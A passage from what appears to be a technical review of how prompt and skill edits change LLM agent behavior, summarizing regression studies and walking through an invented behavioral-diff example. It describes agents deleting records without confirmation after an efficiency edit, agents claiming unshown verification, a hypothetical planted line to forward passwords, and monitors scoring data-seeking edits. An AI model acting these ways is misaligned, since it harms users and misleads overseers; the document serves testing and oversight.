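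Compliance is also a narrow measure of what an agent does. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes how a skill can help an agent find the right file but also lead it to write an unnecessary configuration file, with no change in the pass rate. Measuring only compliance with the rule about the right file would record the improvement and miss the unnecessary file. Skills can also make an agent fail tasks, which the next section covers.

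The study's filter would have excluded the edits to both Claude Code and Grok, because neither the length limit nor the line about matching a post's tone names a command, a path or an identifier. Anthropic could have tested compliance with the length limit by counting the words between tool calls. But if the model had kept every message under 25 words, the edit would have gotten a perfect score even though the agent got worse at coding.

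## Edits that change tasks they do not mention

Wang and colleagues found small effects on requests that didn't need a new rule, but they checked only whether an answer used a certain command or path, not whether the agent did those tasks any worse. In *The Regression Tax*, Tank and Nama (2026) tested for worse performance on office work by giving agents the same tasks with and without skills and counting gains and regressions separately.

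### What skill libraries fixed and broke

Tank and Nama used two benchmarks. OfficeQA-Pro has 94 questions about U.S. Treasury documents, and an answer counts as correct if it is within about 1% of the true value. SpreadsheetBench has 392 tasks from Excel forums, in which the agent edits a workbook and a program checks the values in certain cells. Three pairings of harness and model attempted every task: OpenCode with MiniMax-M2.7, Codex with GPT-5.4-mini, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

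Each pairing worked under four conditions, once without skills and once with each of three skill libraries (sets of skills installed together), for a total of 486 × 3 × 4 = 5,832 runs. To build the libraries, Tank and Nama listed recurring errors from the runs without skills. They then gave the same list to three skill-writing tools, one from Anthropic, one from OpenAI and one of their own, which produced libraries of 3 to 23 skills. Installing a library is a much larger edit than adding one line, but only the skills' names and descriptions are always in the model's context.

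Three skill libraries, three pairings and two benchmarks give 18 comparisons with runs without skills. Across all 18, agents gained on 553 tasks (12.6%) and regressed on 324 (7.4%), so regressions canceled 59% of the gains and the pass rate rose by 5.2 points. Each comparison had between 2 and 41 regressions.

The counts for Claude Code on the Treasury questions show why the two numbers are worth separating:

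| Tool that wrote the library | Gains | Regressions | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's | 10 | 2 | +8 |
| OpenAI's | 12 | 7 | +5 |
| Tank and Nama's | 11 | 4 | +7 |

The library with the fewest gains had the best net result because it broke the fewest tasks. This isn't always true. On SpreadsheetBench, the best libraries often had more gains and fewer regressions. The gains are probably also overstated, because the skills were based on failures in the same tasks that Tank and Nama used to test them.

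### Three proposed causes

Tank and Nama compared trajectories with and without skills for all 81 regressions on the Treasury questions and attributed most of the regressions to three causes.

#### A description that acts while the skill stays closed

Installing skills can change an agent's behavior even if the agent never opens them. Tank and Nama call this "skill-description osmosis" and attribute 14 of the 81 regressions to it. In one case, Sonnet 4.6 had to compute a moving average of a customs-duty rate for 1939 to 1941. Without skills, it correctly answered 37.708%. With any of the three libraries installed, it answered 38.757%, without opening a skill in any of those runs. Some of the skill descriptions contained the words "revised" and "customs", and Tank and Nama think these words drew the agent toward a revised figure.

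In one spreadsheet task, the user asked for "the number of the last day" from a list of dates. Without skills, MiniMax-M2.7 wrote 10, the day of the month, which was the expected answer. With each skill library, it wrote 45301, the serial number Excel uses to store January 10, 2024. One of the installed descriptions dealt with Excel number formats and integers. The request allows both readings, so a few words about number formats could have been enough to change which one the model chose.

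#### A procedure that displaces correct reading of the input

In 59 of the 81 cases, the agent opened a skill and then read the wrong table, year or definition on a question it had previously read correctly. Tank and Nama call this "grounding displacement". For example, MiniMax-M2.7 had to find the difference between U.S. public-works spending in 1934 and 1946. Without skills, it read 549 and 407 (in millions of dollars) and correctly answered 142. With two skills open, one of them about finding figures in documents, it read 949 and 407, subtracted correctly, and answered 542.

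Tank and Nama conclude that the skill sent the agent to the wrong figure. But 549 and 949 differ only in their first digit, so an agent that misread that digit would have given the same answer.

#### A procedure that displaces checking of the output

"Verification displacement" means that an agent following a skill's procedure skips a check it would otherwise have made on its own answer. Tank and Nama illustrate it with a question that asked for the absolute percentage change in a Treasury fund's assets. The agent answered 4.815 without skills and −4.816 with them. It could have caught the minus sign by rereading the question.

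This cause has the least evidence. Tank and Nama counted the minus-sign case as grounding displacement, and they attribute none of the 81 regressions to verification displacement alone, though three cases combine it with a reading error. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* has a clearer example. A skill ended with a step to "commit and document", and the agent with the skill stopped there. The agent without it went on to validate its work, and the task's tests depended on that validation. Both agents used about the same number of tokens, so comparing token counts wouldn't have exposed the missing check.

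### How much of this is chance

Tank and Nama ran each condition only once per task, so some of the 324 regressions are run-to-run variation. An agent that passes a task half the time will show a regression in a quarter of all pairs of runs and a gain in another quarter, even if the text is identical. If one task in five were like this and the rest always had the same result, chance alone would produce about 219 gains and 219 regressions. That would leave roughly 334 gains and 105 regressions due to the skills, which would then break about a third as many tasks as they fixed. The one-in-five figure is invented to show how far the 59% could fall. The net change is more reliable, because chance adds as many gains as regressions on average.

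GPT-5.4-mini's spreadsheet results in the study give a rough clue to the real figure. The model opened a skill on at most 1% of these tasks, so on nearly all of them the only change was the skill descriptions in its context. It had 88 gains and 73 regressions. Run-to-run variation would produce a nearly even split like this, but so could descriptions that help some tasks and harm others.

Tank and Nama believe that closed skills helped more often than they harmed, but their comparison overstates the advantage. They compare hundreds of gains without an opened skill with 70 spreadsheet regressions that they attribute to osmosis. They count every such gain, but they count a regression only if other libraries caused the same change or the change matched the wording of a description. The two pairings that seldom opened a skill on these tasks had 243 gains and 188 regressions in total, which is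 a much smaller advantage. Tank and Nama class only six of those regressions as involving an opened skill.

The customs-duty case has a similar weakness. All three comparisons rely on the same single run without skills, so getting the same wrong answer with three separately written libraries is weaker evidence than it seems. If the agent gives the wrong answer, 38.757%, three times out of four whatever is installed, it will get the run without skills right and the three runs with skills wrong about 11% of the time. Among hundreds of tasks, a few such cases are likely. Ten more runs without skills would largely settle whether the libraries caused the error.

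Tank and Nama also checked whether each of the 18 net effects could be chance, using a paired significance test explained in the section on regression suites. Five had a p-value below 0.05. To allow for the number of tests, they lowered the threshold to 0.05 / 18, or 0.0028. Three effects remained significant, all for Claude Code on SpreadsheetBench, where the libraries raised the pass rate by 11 to 12 points. All three were measured against the same runs without skills, so they aren't independent confirmations. The libraries could still have broken tasks in the other 15 cases, because a library with 40 real gains and 40 real regressions would have a net effect of zero.

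Grading errors caused some of the spreadsheet regressions. The grader couldn't calculate several newer Excel functions, so it marked correct formulas as wrong. Tank and Nama attribute 32 of the 243 regressions on that benchmark to this problem. When they rechecked 663 failed workbooks from the runs with skills, they found that 226 were correct. These errors came from the grader rather than the agents' work, although Tank and Nama present them as evidence that skills need better checks. They give corrected scores only for runs with skills, so the corrected net effects are unknown.

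The causes are also less certain than the counts. One author assigned them by reading trajectories, and nobody tested them, for example by deleting a single description and rerunning the task.

Some evidence suggests that irrelevant descriptions usually do little harm. When *Demystifying Agent Skills* increased the number of skills available to an agent from 5 to 100, the share of right skills among those the agent used fell from 29.6% to 3.3%, but its task completion rate stayed stable. The rate can also stay stable because gains on some tasks cancel out regressions on others, as Hu and colleagues observed in some of their experiments on logic and mathematics problems.

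### An irrelevant entry in a shared rules file

In *Instruction Bleed*, Lin and Liu (2026) made a much smaller edit and ran each version more than once. They studied career-ops, an open-source agent that evaluates job advertisements for a candidate. Its instructions are spread over 18 text files and a set of shared rules. One shared rule is a table of job types and the keywords that identify them.

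Lin and Liu added a "Professional Chef" entry to this table, with a note on how to evaluate cooking jobs. None of the 12 job descriptions in the experiment involved cooking. They then had the agent rate how well the candidate's background matched each job, on a scale from 1 to 5. Two other versions of the prompt served as controls: one had an additional 200-line module for evaluating recipes, and the other had different headings, emoji markers and section order but the same meaning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each job three times under each version, for a total of 144 trials.

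For each version, the effect is

Δ = (1 / 12) × Σ [*s*(*x*, edited) − *s*(*x*, original)],

where *s*(*x*, ·) is the average score for job *x* over three runs. The average score under the original prompt was 2.72.

| Edit | Average change in score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant entry in the table | +0.17 | +0.03 to +0.31 |
| Unrelated 200-line module | −0.03 | −0.19 to +0.11 |
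| Different formatting | −0.08 | −0.25 to +0.08 |

None of the agent's recommendations changed, so a test that checked only recommendations would have missed the effect on scores. That effect could still matter if a user ranks jobs by score, and it could change the recommendation for a job close to the cutoff. If the cutoff were 3.5, a job that would have scored 3.4 without the edit would pass.

Lin and Liu see this as interference between unrelated parts of a prompt, but the parts may be partly related. They chose this score because it is the one "most directly downstream" of the edited table. If the agent uses the table to classify a job before scoring the match, changing the table can change the score. The only surprising part is that an entry about chefs affects jobs that have nothing to do with cooking.

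The statistical evidence is also weak. The score rose for 8 of the 12 jobs, and if rises and falls were equally likely, at least 8 rises would occur 19% of the time. The published effect size (0.63 standard deviations of the change between versions) gives a p-value of about 0.05 in a paired t-test. Lin and Liu announce a second set of significance tests, with a correction for multiple comparisons, but don't report the results. A correction is less necessary because they named the chef entry as the main test.

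They also claim too much when they say the controls rule out effects of added length and format, because the controls' intervals include drops of 0.19 and 0.25, both larger than the effect of the chef entry. The result for the recipe module does agree with the study of skill revisions, in which unrelated text had no detectable effect. The experiment makes it plausible that an irrelevant entry can interfere, but a replication with more jobs and a second agent would be more useful than any further analysis of these 12 jobs.

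### Why a heading is not a boundary

A change under one heading of a prompt can affect tasks described under another, because of how a language model processes its context. Headings resemble the modules of a program, but programmers can be fairly sure that changing a function in one module won't affect a function in another unless the two share data.

Most language models use attention. At each position *i* in the text, an attention unit in the model computes a score *s*(*i*, *j*) for every position *j* up to and including *i*. It turns these scores into weights:

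*w*(*i*, *j*) = exp(*s*(*i*, *j*)) / Σₖ exp(*s*(*i*, *k*)),

where the sum runs over all positions *k* up to *i*. The unit then adds up information from all these positions, each multiplied by its weight. Nothing in the formula refers to sections or files. A heading such as "### Persona" is a few more tokens in the same sum.

Every earlier token gets some weight because an exponential is never zero. The weights add up to 1, so adding a token reduces the weight of all the others. Suppose the exponentials for the existing text add up to 99 and those for the chef entry add up to 1. The entry then gets 1% of the weight, and the weight of every other token shrinks by 1%.

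This makes interference possible but doesn't prove that it happens. The exponentials for the chef entry could add up to 0.0001 instead of 1, which would make their effect on the final score far too small to notice. Models are also trained on a huge number of documents with headings and have probably learned to treat text under a different heading as less relevant. Lin and Liu acknowledge that the lack of a boundary "does not by itself prove leakage in any particular system". Developers have to measure whether two sections affect each other, because the architecture doesn't guarantee that they won't.

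The reliable way to keep a piece of text from affecting a decision is to leave it out of the model call. A skill's body is left out until the agent opens the skill, but its description is included before then. Lin and Liu leave open whether providers could offer a middle option, such as storing parts of a prompt separately and limiting attention between them.

### Where a targeted edit takes effect

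Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied edits made to fix a particular kind of failure. Such edits are more common than installing whole libraries, as Tank and Nama did, or adding something irrelevant on purpose, as Lin and Liu did. The system in *SkillFocus* revises one shared skill for a whole benchmark. Before running any task, it lists the requirements that recur across the tasks, such as writing an exact formula into specified cells. In each round it picks one requirement that many tasks still fail and edits the skill to address it.

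The researchers then compared the net change on tasks with that requirement and on tasks without it:

| Benchmark | What the edit was for | Tasks with the requirement | Net change there | Other tasks | Net change there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | Formulas in specified cells | 89 | +46.1 points | 31 | +16.1 points |
| LiveMath (research mathematics) | Choosing the strongest supported claim | 31 | +6.5 points | 22 | +4.5 points |
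| SearchQA (trivia questions) | Giving the type of answer requested | 93 | +1.1 points | 107 | 0.0 points |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | Ending sentences with an emoji | 3 | 0.0 points | 86 | +8.1 points |

The edit for SpreadsheetBench changed a step that told the agent to confirm that the target cells contain the expected values. The new version also tells the agent to reopen the saved file and check the actual values, "not only the formula string". The edit repaired 42 of the 89 tasks it was meant for and broke one. Of the other 31 tasks, it repaired seven and broke two. Reopening a file is useful for many spreadsheet tasks, so the gains on the other tasks make sense. Two of the three broken tasks were ones the edit wasn't meant for, but three cases are too few to conclude much.

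On IFBench, the edit did not improve results on the three tasks with the emoji requirement, but a net seven more of the other tasks passed. A reviewer who tested only the edit's stated purpose would have rejected it as useless. Some of the seven may be due to chance, and the changes in the LiveMath and SearchQA rows are one or two tasks per group.

The edits in the table also don't show how often a targeted edit does harm overall, because for three of the benchmarks, Wang, Gong and colleagues give figures for edits that had already passed a check for improvement. The system proposed 20 edits in its main runs and kept seven.

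### Relevant skills that lead to wrong results

Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, found that when a skill caused a failure, the main problem was rarely that it didn't fit the task, so better skill descriptions are unlikely to prevent most of the harm. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenCode on two benchmarks of practical and programming tasks, with no skill, with the benchmark's own skill, and with similar skills from public sharing sites. They looked for tasks on which a run with one skill failed and another run, without a skill or with a different one, passed. After removing doubtful cases, they had 125 failures. In only two of them was the main problem that the skill shouldn't have applied to the task.

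In 86 of the 125, the agent used a relevant skill but got part of the task wrong or left it out. One task asked for net exports as a percentage of GDP. The agent with the skill wrote the ratio without converting it, while the agent in the comparison run multiplied it by 100. Another task required a demonstration program with several configurable settings, including those of the model. The skill's example showed settings for document search but none for the model, and the agent built only the ones in the example. The agent seems to have treated the example as the full list of requirements.

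In 24 cases the agent put a plausible result in the wrong place, and in 13 the problem was in the software environment. One agent found an old version of a spreadsheet package, installed a newer one, and tested its code with that, but the grader used the version in the repository.

A newly installed skill causes a regression when a task that passes without it fails with it, but only 38 of the 125 failures come from a comparison with a run without skills. In the other 87, the agent failed with one skill and passed with another. Dong and colleagues counted a case among the 38 if the run without skills had also passed, so in most of the 87 the skill may simply have failed to help. The 87 cases also affect the breakdown of causes, since errors in carrying out the task account for 69 of them but only 17 of the 38.

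Dong and colleagues went looking for failures, so their counts don't measure how common such failures are. SkillsBench, one of the two benchmarks, gives a better indication. Dong and colleagues report that its creators found that hand-picked skills raised the average pass rate but lowered the pass rate on 16 of 84 tasks.

#### Tasks that still pass but cost more

The study also found 182 cases in which the agent passed both with and without the skill, or with two different skills, but one run used more tokens and more time than the other, and more than twice as much of at least one. In 114 cases the main reason was extra work that the skill prompted, and in 67 of these the extra work was excessive checking, such as repeated tests and rebuilds. A longer prompt was the main reason in only 46 cases.

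This seems to contradict Tank and Nama, who recommend putting more checks into skills, but the two studies measured different things, and a check can both prevent an error and waste time. The wording of the check probably matters a good deal. "Run the full test suite and fix all failures" applies to every task, however small, while rereading the saved cells takes one step and catches a common mistake. A reviewer can't tell from the pass rate alone which kind of check an edit has added.

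### What to test beyond the stated purpose

People usually edit a prompt or skill to fix a failure, so the obvious test is whether the edit fixes it. The reviewer should also test tasks the agent passed before the edit, because only these can regress. Some of these tasks should share vocabulary or materials with the edit but not need it, such as a customs question when the new text mentions customs. Others should need the skill but differ from its examples in a unit, a file location or a required setting.

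If an edit changes a description or adds a skill, the reviewer must include sessions in which the agent never opens that skill. Tank and Nama recommend comparing at least three conditions: no library, descriptions only, and descriptions with bodies available. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) proposes a related comparison between no skills, skills a person has picked for the task, and a full library the agent has to choose from. Comparing the last two shows how much worse the agent performs when it has to find the right skill itself.

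Besides passes and failures, the reviewer should record the tokens and time used on tasks that still pass. If the agent gives scores, the reviewer should compare those as well as the decisions based on them. Running the old text several times before testing the new one also helps, because if the agent sometimes fails a task with the old text, a failure with the new text is weak evidence that the edit broke anything.

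No team can test every combination of skills. Lin and Liu note that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, has more than 10,000 user-written skills, which makes about 50 million pairs. They suggest testing a random sample or favoring pairs that are close in meaning. Most users install far fewer skills, so a team can start with the ones its agents have and test an edit with all of them installed.

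## Judging an edit from its text, and comparing behavior before and after

An agent that edits its own skills several times a day can produce edits faster than a team can test them. Some researchers therefore try to predict an edit's effect from its text alone, which takes a few model calls instead of hundreds of agent runs.

### Scoring an edit for one trait

*Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (Leshin, Shah and Timmis, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, scores edits by how far they push an agent to seek sensitive data such as passwords. The method uses text embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a model computes from texts. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

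Let *e*₀ and *e*₁ be the embeddings of the old and new skill file, each scaled to length 1. The direction of the edit is

*d* = (*e*₁ − *e*₀) / ‖*e*₁ − *e*₀‖,

and its score is *w* · *d* + *b*. The weights *w*, which the paper calls the trait vector, and the constant *b* come from a linear regression on edits with known labels, from −1 (much more protective of data) to +1 (much more data-seeking).

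For example, suppose each vector had two numbers instead of 4,096, with *e*₀ = (1, 0) and *e*₁ = (0.96, 0.28). The difference is (−0.04, 0.28), or about (−0.14, 0.99) when scaled to length 1. With *w* = (0.1, 0.3) and *b* = 0, the score is about 0.28, so the edit makes the skill more data-seeking.

For training data, the researchers took 63 public skills and wrote a new version of each that clearly raised or lowered the trait. For five of the skills, they wrote one version that raised it and one that lowered it, making 68 pairs. They labeled some pairs themselves, had Claude Opus 4.6 label the rest, and reviewed all of its labels. To test the method, they scored each pair using weights fitted to the other 67.

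The score had the right sign for 62 of the 68 pairs (91.2%), and the six wrong scores were close to zero. A baseline that looked for words such as "credentials" near verbs of taking or sending got 63.2% right, and for 14 pairs none of its rules matched. Leshin and colleagues also asked GPT-5.4 whether each edit raised or lowered the trait, and it was right every time. They recommend a language model for high-stakes decisions, and their method for frequent monitoring because it is fast and always gives the same score for the same input.

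The test set contains no neutral edits, although the paper notes that the vast majority of real edits are benign. The 91.2% therefore doesn't measure false alarms. Suppose five edits in 1,000 are harmful, and a threshold catches all five but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. A reviewer would get about 55 alarms, 50 of them false. In a live trial with a Hermes agent, the edit with the largest score added a good deal of functionality for remote logins and virtual machines. It was sensible to flag that edit, but one example isn't enough to estimate an error rate.

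Scaling *d* to length 1 also removes the size of the change, so one added sentence can score as high as a rewritten page. That suits a reviewer who worries about small edits. Leshin and colleagues also suggest adding up a skill's scores over successive commits to estimate its current level, but that total depends on how people split their work. Ten small commits that all point the same way would count about ten times as much as one commit that made all the same changes.

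A more basic limit is that nobody ran an agent to see whether it sought more data. People labeled the edits by reading what the text tells an agent to do, so the accuracy figure measures agreement with those readers.

### A model that reads both versions

SkillPivot, the system in Feng, Wang and Sun (2026), in *A Wrong Turn Does Not Ruin the Journey*, uses a language model as the reader. It revises skills after failures by finding the step where a run went wrong, having a stronger model continue from there, and drafting a small edit from the difference between the two endings. Before the edit takes effect, a language model reads the old and new skill and gives two scores between 0 and 1:

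- **No regression:** whether the useful rules survive, meaning that the edit doesn't delete, weaken or contradict them without good reason.
- **Generalizable rule:** whether the new guidance applies beyond the failures that prompted it.

SkillPivot adopts the edit only if both scores reach 0.5, and otherwise keeps the old skill. "Regression" here means the loss of a rule in the text, not a failed task. According to the paper, the system stores successful runs to test whether an update damages working behavior, but the gate described there compares only the old and new texts.

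On ToolQA, a benchmark of questions that require tools, successive edits based on six groups of tasks raised the average success rate from 53.2% to 59.4%. The edits based on the fourth group barely changed the average (57.3% to 57.4%) but lowered success on the fifth group from 58.4% to 54.5%, a drop much larger than the variation across three repeated runs. SkillPivot adopts only edits that pass the gate, so the text reviewer must have approved the edits that caused the drop.

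When Feng and colleagues removed the gate, accuracy was slightly higher in some groups. They argue that the gate is still worthwhile because bad edits would otherwise accumulate over many rounds. This is plausible, but they don't measure it.

### What a reader of the text can know

Both methods take little enough effort to use on every edit, including those an agent makes overnight. Reading an edit can also reveal dangers that tests would miss. For example, a test might never trigger a line that tells an agent to forward passwords whenever a customer mentions a certain product, but any careful reader would object to it.

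Neither method runs the agent, though, so both are poor at finding effects that the text doesn't suggest. The length limit in Claude Code doesn't mention code, and the line that told Grok to match a post's tone doesn't mention hate speech, so a scorer trained to detect either harm would probably have found little evidence of it in the text.

Even when a reader can guess the direction of an edit's effect from its text, the size of the effect depends on the model. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) compares coding requests that differ in a single verb. Asking the small model Qwen3-8B to "write" a function often led it to call a tool, while asking it to "discuss" the function could lead it to answer directly. A reader would expect some difference between the two verbs, but couldn't tell from the words how often changing the verb would change whether the model called a tool.

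Asking the agent what it would do isn't reliable either. In a study of agents' habits covered below, 14 models answered multiple-choice questions about their own typical behavior. The most frequent answer matched the most common behavior on only 51% of questions, compared with 33% for random choices. A model might do better at predicting the effect of a specific edit, but that would need testing too.

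### A behavioral diff, step by step

All numbers in this example are invented. An agent looks after customer records and email for a sales team, and someone adds a line to its system prompt:

```diff
+ Work efficiently and avoid unnecessary back-and-forth with the user.
```

The team picks forty tasks, ten each for looking up a record, drafting an email, sending an email, and deleting duplicate records. None of the tasks mentions efficiency.

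**Running both versions.** The agent attempts each of the 40 tasks five times with the new prompt and ten times with the old one. The old-prompt runs are split into two sets of five, so that the team can also compare old with old. That makes 600 runs, each starting from a fresh copy of the data. Anthropic's tool for developing skills works in a similar way. According to *Improving skill-creator*, separate agents run the tests, each in a clean context, because text left over from one test could affect the next. In Anthropic's *Skill Creator*, a sample request is for ten runs of a skill to show how much the results vary.

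The team saves every trajectory and extracts the result, tool calls, refusals, questions to the user, and cost. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do this with OpenTelemetry, a common standard for software logs. Each user request gets one trace, which contains a timed entry for every model call, tool call and memory access. A test can check the trace automatically, for example for an unexpected "I cannot help you with that". The framework can also replace the model with prepared answers to make tests repeatable, but a behavioral diff can't use this option because the prepared answers don't change when the prompt does.

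*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) records the order of tool calls separately from their arguments, which is useful when comparing runs before and after an edit. The paper's hypothesis is that the order varies much less than the arguments do. If so, a changed order is a clearer sign of an edit's effect than changed arguments are. However, two runs with the same order can still delete different records.

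**Comparing frequencies.** The results look like this:

| | Old prompt, first 200 runs | Old prompt, second 200 runs | New prompt, 200 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task succeeded | 82% | 80.5% | 81.5% |
| Agent asked for confirmation | 62% | 59% | 19% |
| Agent refused | 2% | 2.5% | 2% |
| Average tool calls | 14.2 | 14.5 | 13.1 |
| Average cost | $0.31 | $0.32 | $0.28 |

The change in success rate is no larger than the difference between the two old batches. But the agent asked for confirmation in 60.5% of runs before the edit and in 19% after it, a drop of 41.5 points, while the old batches differed by only 3 points.

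Runs of the same task aren't independent, because an agent that asks once will probably ask again. If all the runs were independent, the standard error of that drop would be about 3.7 points. In the extreme case where all runs of a task behave alike, the team has only 40 independent observations per version, and the standard error is about 10 points. Even then, the drop is far too large to be chance.

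**Grouping the changed cases.** The next table counts the runs with a request for confirmation, out of 50 for each kind of task:

| Kind of task | Old prompt, first batch | Old prompt, second batch | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a record | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Drafting an email | 30 | 28 | 6 |
| Sending an email | 42 | 41 | 24 |
| Deleting records | 46 | 44 | 6 |

The author of the line probably wanted fewer questions about drafts, but did not want fewer questions before deletions. *SkillLens* (2026), an interface for reviewing skill revisions, does this kind of sorting. It groups cases by whether they went from correct to wrong, went from wrong to correct, or stayed the same, and lets the user open the cases in each group. In this example, the important change would be hidden among the cases that stayed correct unless the team also sorted them by behavior.

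**Showing pairs of trajectories.** A reviewer now reads the old and new trajectories for a few deletion tasks side by side. With the old prompt, the agent finds 214 likely duplicates, lists them and asks whether to go ahead. With the new one, it finds the same 214 and deletes them without asking. The reviewer can also see that the success rate didn't change because the simulated user in these tests always says yes, so asking never affected the result.

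Real users sometimes say no when an agent asks them to confirm a deletion. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 deletion requests are mistakes that the user would catch if asked. The old agent asked in 90% of deletion runs, so about two of the 20 mistaken deletions would go through. The new agent asked in 12%, so about 18 would go through.

Because reading every pair of runs takes too long, a language model can do some of the sorting. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) compares an agent before and after training, but the same method can be used for an edit. Claude Opus 4.8 read pairs of runs in which the first failed and the second passed, and traced each failure to the point where the two runs diverged. The researchers then checked its reports against the raw logs. On one library task, the untrained model produced a partial file of 44 books, read the same file back, and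 declared the catalogue complete. The trained model compared two views of the workbook and confirmed that both listed the same 347 authors. Simple counts may not show such differences. On 731 coding tasks in the same study, the two models averaged similar numbers of calls to inspect files (25.6 and 23.9).

### Measuring habits with AgentHabit

*AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) measures agents' habits across everyday tasks such as planning a trip or comparing loans. It describes an agent's behavior on 23 axes, each with a definition, a set of labels, and a rule for choosing between them. One axis is how the agent handles missing information. The agent can ask and wait, answer and ask, state its assumptions, leave them unstated, or leave out part of the answer without saying so. Other axes cover when the agent searches the web, whether it checks its results, and how it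 responds to conflicting requirements.

The axes came from 408 trajectories of eight models. Three authors and three language models read all the trajectories and proposed 716 candidates, which the researchers merged and revised down to 23. They then ran 18 models three times on each of 86 new tasks, with GPT-5.6 Sol playing the user.

A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, labeled each trajectory three times, with the agent's identity hidden. It labeled one axis at a time and cited its evidence. To check the labels, three people labeled 17 trajectories on all 23 axes, or 391 items. At least two of them agreed on 364 items, and Qwen's labels matched the majority on 84% of those. But any two of them agreed on only 63% of items on average, so some labels are hard even for careful people to apply. The 84% may be slightly high, because the researchers chose Qwen from four candidates using the same items.

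The results also show why a behavioral diff has to compare runs of the old version with each other. On a separate set of 17 tasks, two runs on the same task got the same label 64% of the time when they came from the same model and 53% of the time when they came from different models, so much of the difference between any two runs is ordinary variation. A model's habits become recognizable over many tasks. When the researchers built a profile of each model from half of the tasks, the closest profile from the other half belonged to the same model 90% of the time.

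#### Habits that a prompt could change

Song and colleagues then added one instruction at a time to the system prompt of two open Google models, Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 4 12B. Each instruction asked for whichever behavior the model had shown least often on one axis. The table gives the share of labels that matched the requested behavior, before and after the edit:

| Behavior that the instruction asked for | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 12B |
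|---|---|---|
| Use decorative symbols throughout | 16.5% → 98.4% | 3.2% → 96.5% |
| Discuss something other than the request | 1.9% → 100.0% | 4.4% → 98.8% |
| Ask the user questions before and after the first answer | 6.3% → 52.7% | 6.1% → 61.6% |
| Claim to have checked a result without showing the check | 2.2% → 46.5% | 1.3% → 8.9% |
| Explain findings in detail between tool calls | 0.6% → 2.7% | 7.6% → 17.4% |
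| Cite sources for all important claims | 4.1% → 6.6% | 3.2% → 8.5% |
| Leave the main judgment open | 2.2% → 3.1% | 1.3% → 0.4% |

Across all 23 axes, the average rate rose from 3.6% to 23.0% in the larger model and from 3.3% to 21.5% in the smaller one. A few large effects account for much of the increase; the median rise was only 5.8 points in the larger model and 8.1 in the smaller. Every instruction was a short paragraph, so a reviewer could not have used length to predict which ones would work.

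Some rates are low partly because they count cases where the agent had no chance to follow the instruction. For example, one instruction told the agent to restore a dropped requirement after the user's reminder, which it can't do if the user never gives one. The experiment also used mostly unusual requests, so it shows how hard it is to get a model to do things it rarely does. Ordinary edits may work better, although asking for sources is an ordinary edit and it hardly worked.

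The model an agent runs on may limit how far prompts and skills can change its habits. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), which draws on 345,667 public trajectories, reports stable behavioral differences between models after controlling for the task and the harness.

#### Habits that changed without being the target

The judge labeled all 23 axes in every run, so the experiment also measured side effects. The change on an axis is the total variation distance

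change = ½ × Σₖ |*p*₁(*k*) − *p*₀(*k*)|,

where *p*₀(*k*) and *p*₁(*k*) are the shares of label *k* before and after the edit. It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if they have no label in common. With only two labels, it equals the change in either rate, so the drop in confirmations in the invented example would be 0.415.

In Gemma 4 31B, the average change was 0.294 on the axis that an instruction targeted and 0.100 on the other 22. For six of the 23 instructions, the change on the targeted axis was no larger than the average change on the other axes. The instruction to discuss something else had by far the largest side effects, with an average change of 0.545 on the other axes, as expected when an agent stops doing the task.

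Much of the average side effect of 0.100 may be noise. The paper doesn't compare unedited runs with other unedited runs on the same tasks. The nearest figure it gives is 0.089, the average distance between two profiles of the same model built from separate halves of the tasks. The comparison is rough because the two figures involve different numbers of runs and different tasks, but it suggests that most of these instructions had small side effects, if any.

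### What a behavioral diff can miss

A behavioral diff covers only the situations in its tasks. The team in the invented example would have learned nothing about deletions if all 40 tasks had been about email. A simulated user may also never get angry or change the subject. Adding tasks from real logs helps, but an edit can bring in new kinds of users, as may have happened with Grok.

Rare actions are hard to detect even with the right tasks. If an action never appears in *n* independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence). After 200 runs without the action, the agent might still take it in 1.5% of cases. To have a 95% chance of seeing an action that occurs once in 1,000 runs, a team needs about 3,000 runs. For dangerous actions, reading the text and blocking the action in the harness take less work than running that many tests, and blocking is also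 more reliable.

Errors by an automated judge usually make a change look smaller. If the judge makes equally many mistakes under both versions,

measured change = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true change,

where sensitivity is the share of real cases that the judge marks and specificity is the share of other cases that it correctly leaves unmarked. If both are 85%, a real drop of 40 points appears as 28. A rare behavior can almost disappear. If its true rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the measured rate goes from 15.7% to 16.4%, because nearly all the marked cases are false alarms.

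A judge's mistakes distort the comparison more when they differ between the two versions. If an edit makes the agent write "I have verified this" more often, a careless judge will report more verification, even if the agent checks no more than before. AgentHabit has a separate label for checks that the agent claims but doesn't show. It also kept the system prompt from the judge, so the judge couldn't see which behavior the edit was meant to produce. Anthropic's comparison agents likewise don't know which skill version produced an output. Two competent judges can still disagree, as Zhang and Guo found with the rewritten questions in AgentDiff.

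A team can check for many important actions with a short program instead of a judge. For example, the program can search the log for deletions the agent made without first asking the user. Wang and colleagues name graders like this as a next step for their study of skill revisions.

A comparison can also turn up too many differences. If a team tests 23 habits, chance will often make at least one seem to have changed, as with the many evaluations in a line ablation. An edit may also cause real but harmless changes, such as more headings, a different search order and more suggested next steps. A reviewer who has to read about all of these may skim past the missing confirmation.

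Sorting the changes by possible damage works better than sorting them by size, because a change in decorative symbols can easily be larger than a change in deletions. Actions that nobody can undo should come first, and the team should decide on the order before it sees the results. In the invented example, the report would begin with the deletions, which the agent asked about first in 46 and 44 of 50 runs under the old prompt and in 6 under the new one. The saving of three or four cents per run would come near the end.

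## Regression suites and the test for accepting a self-edit

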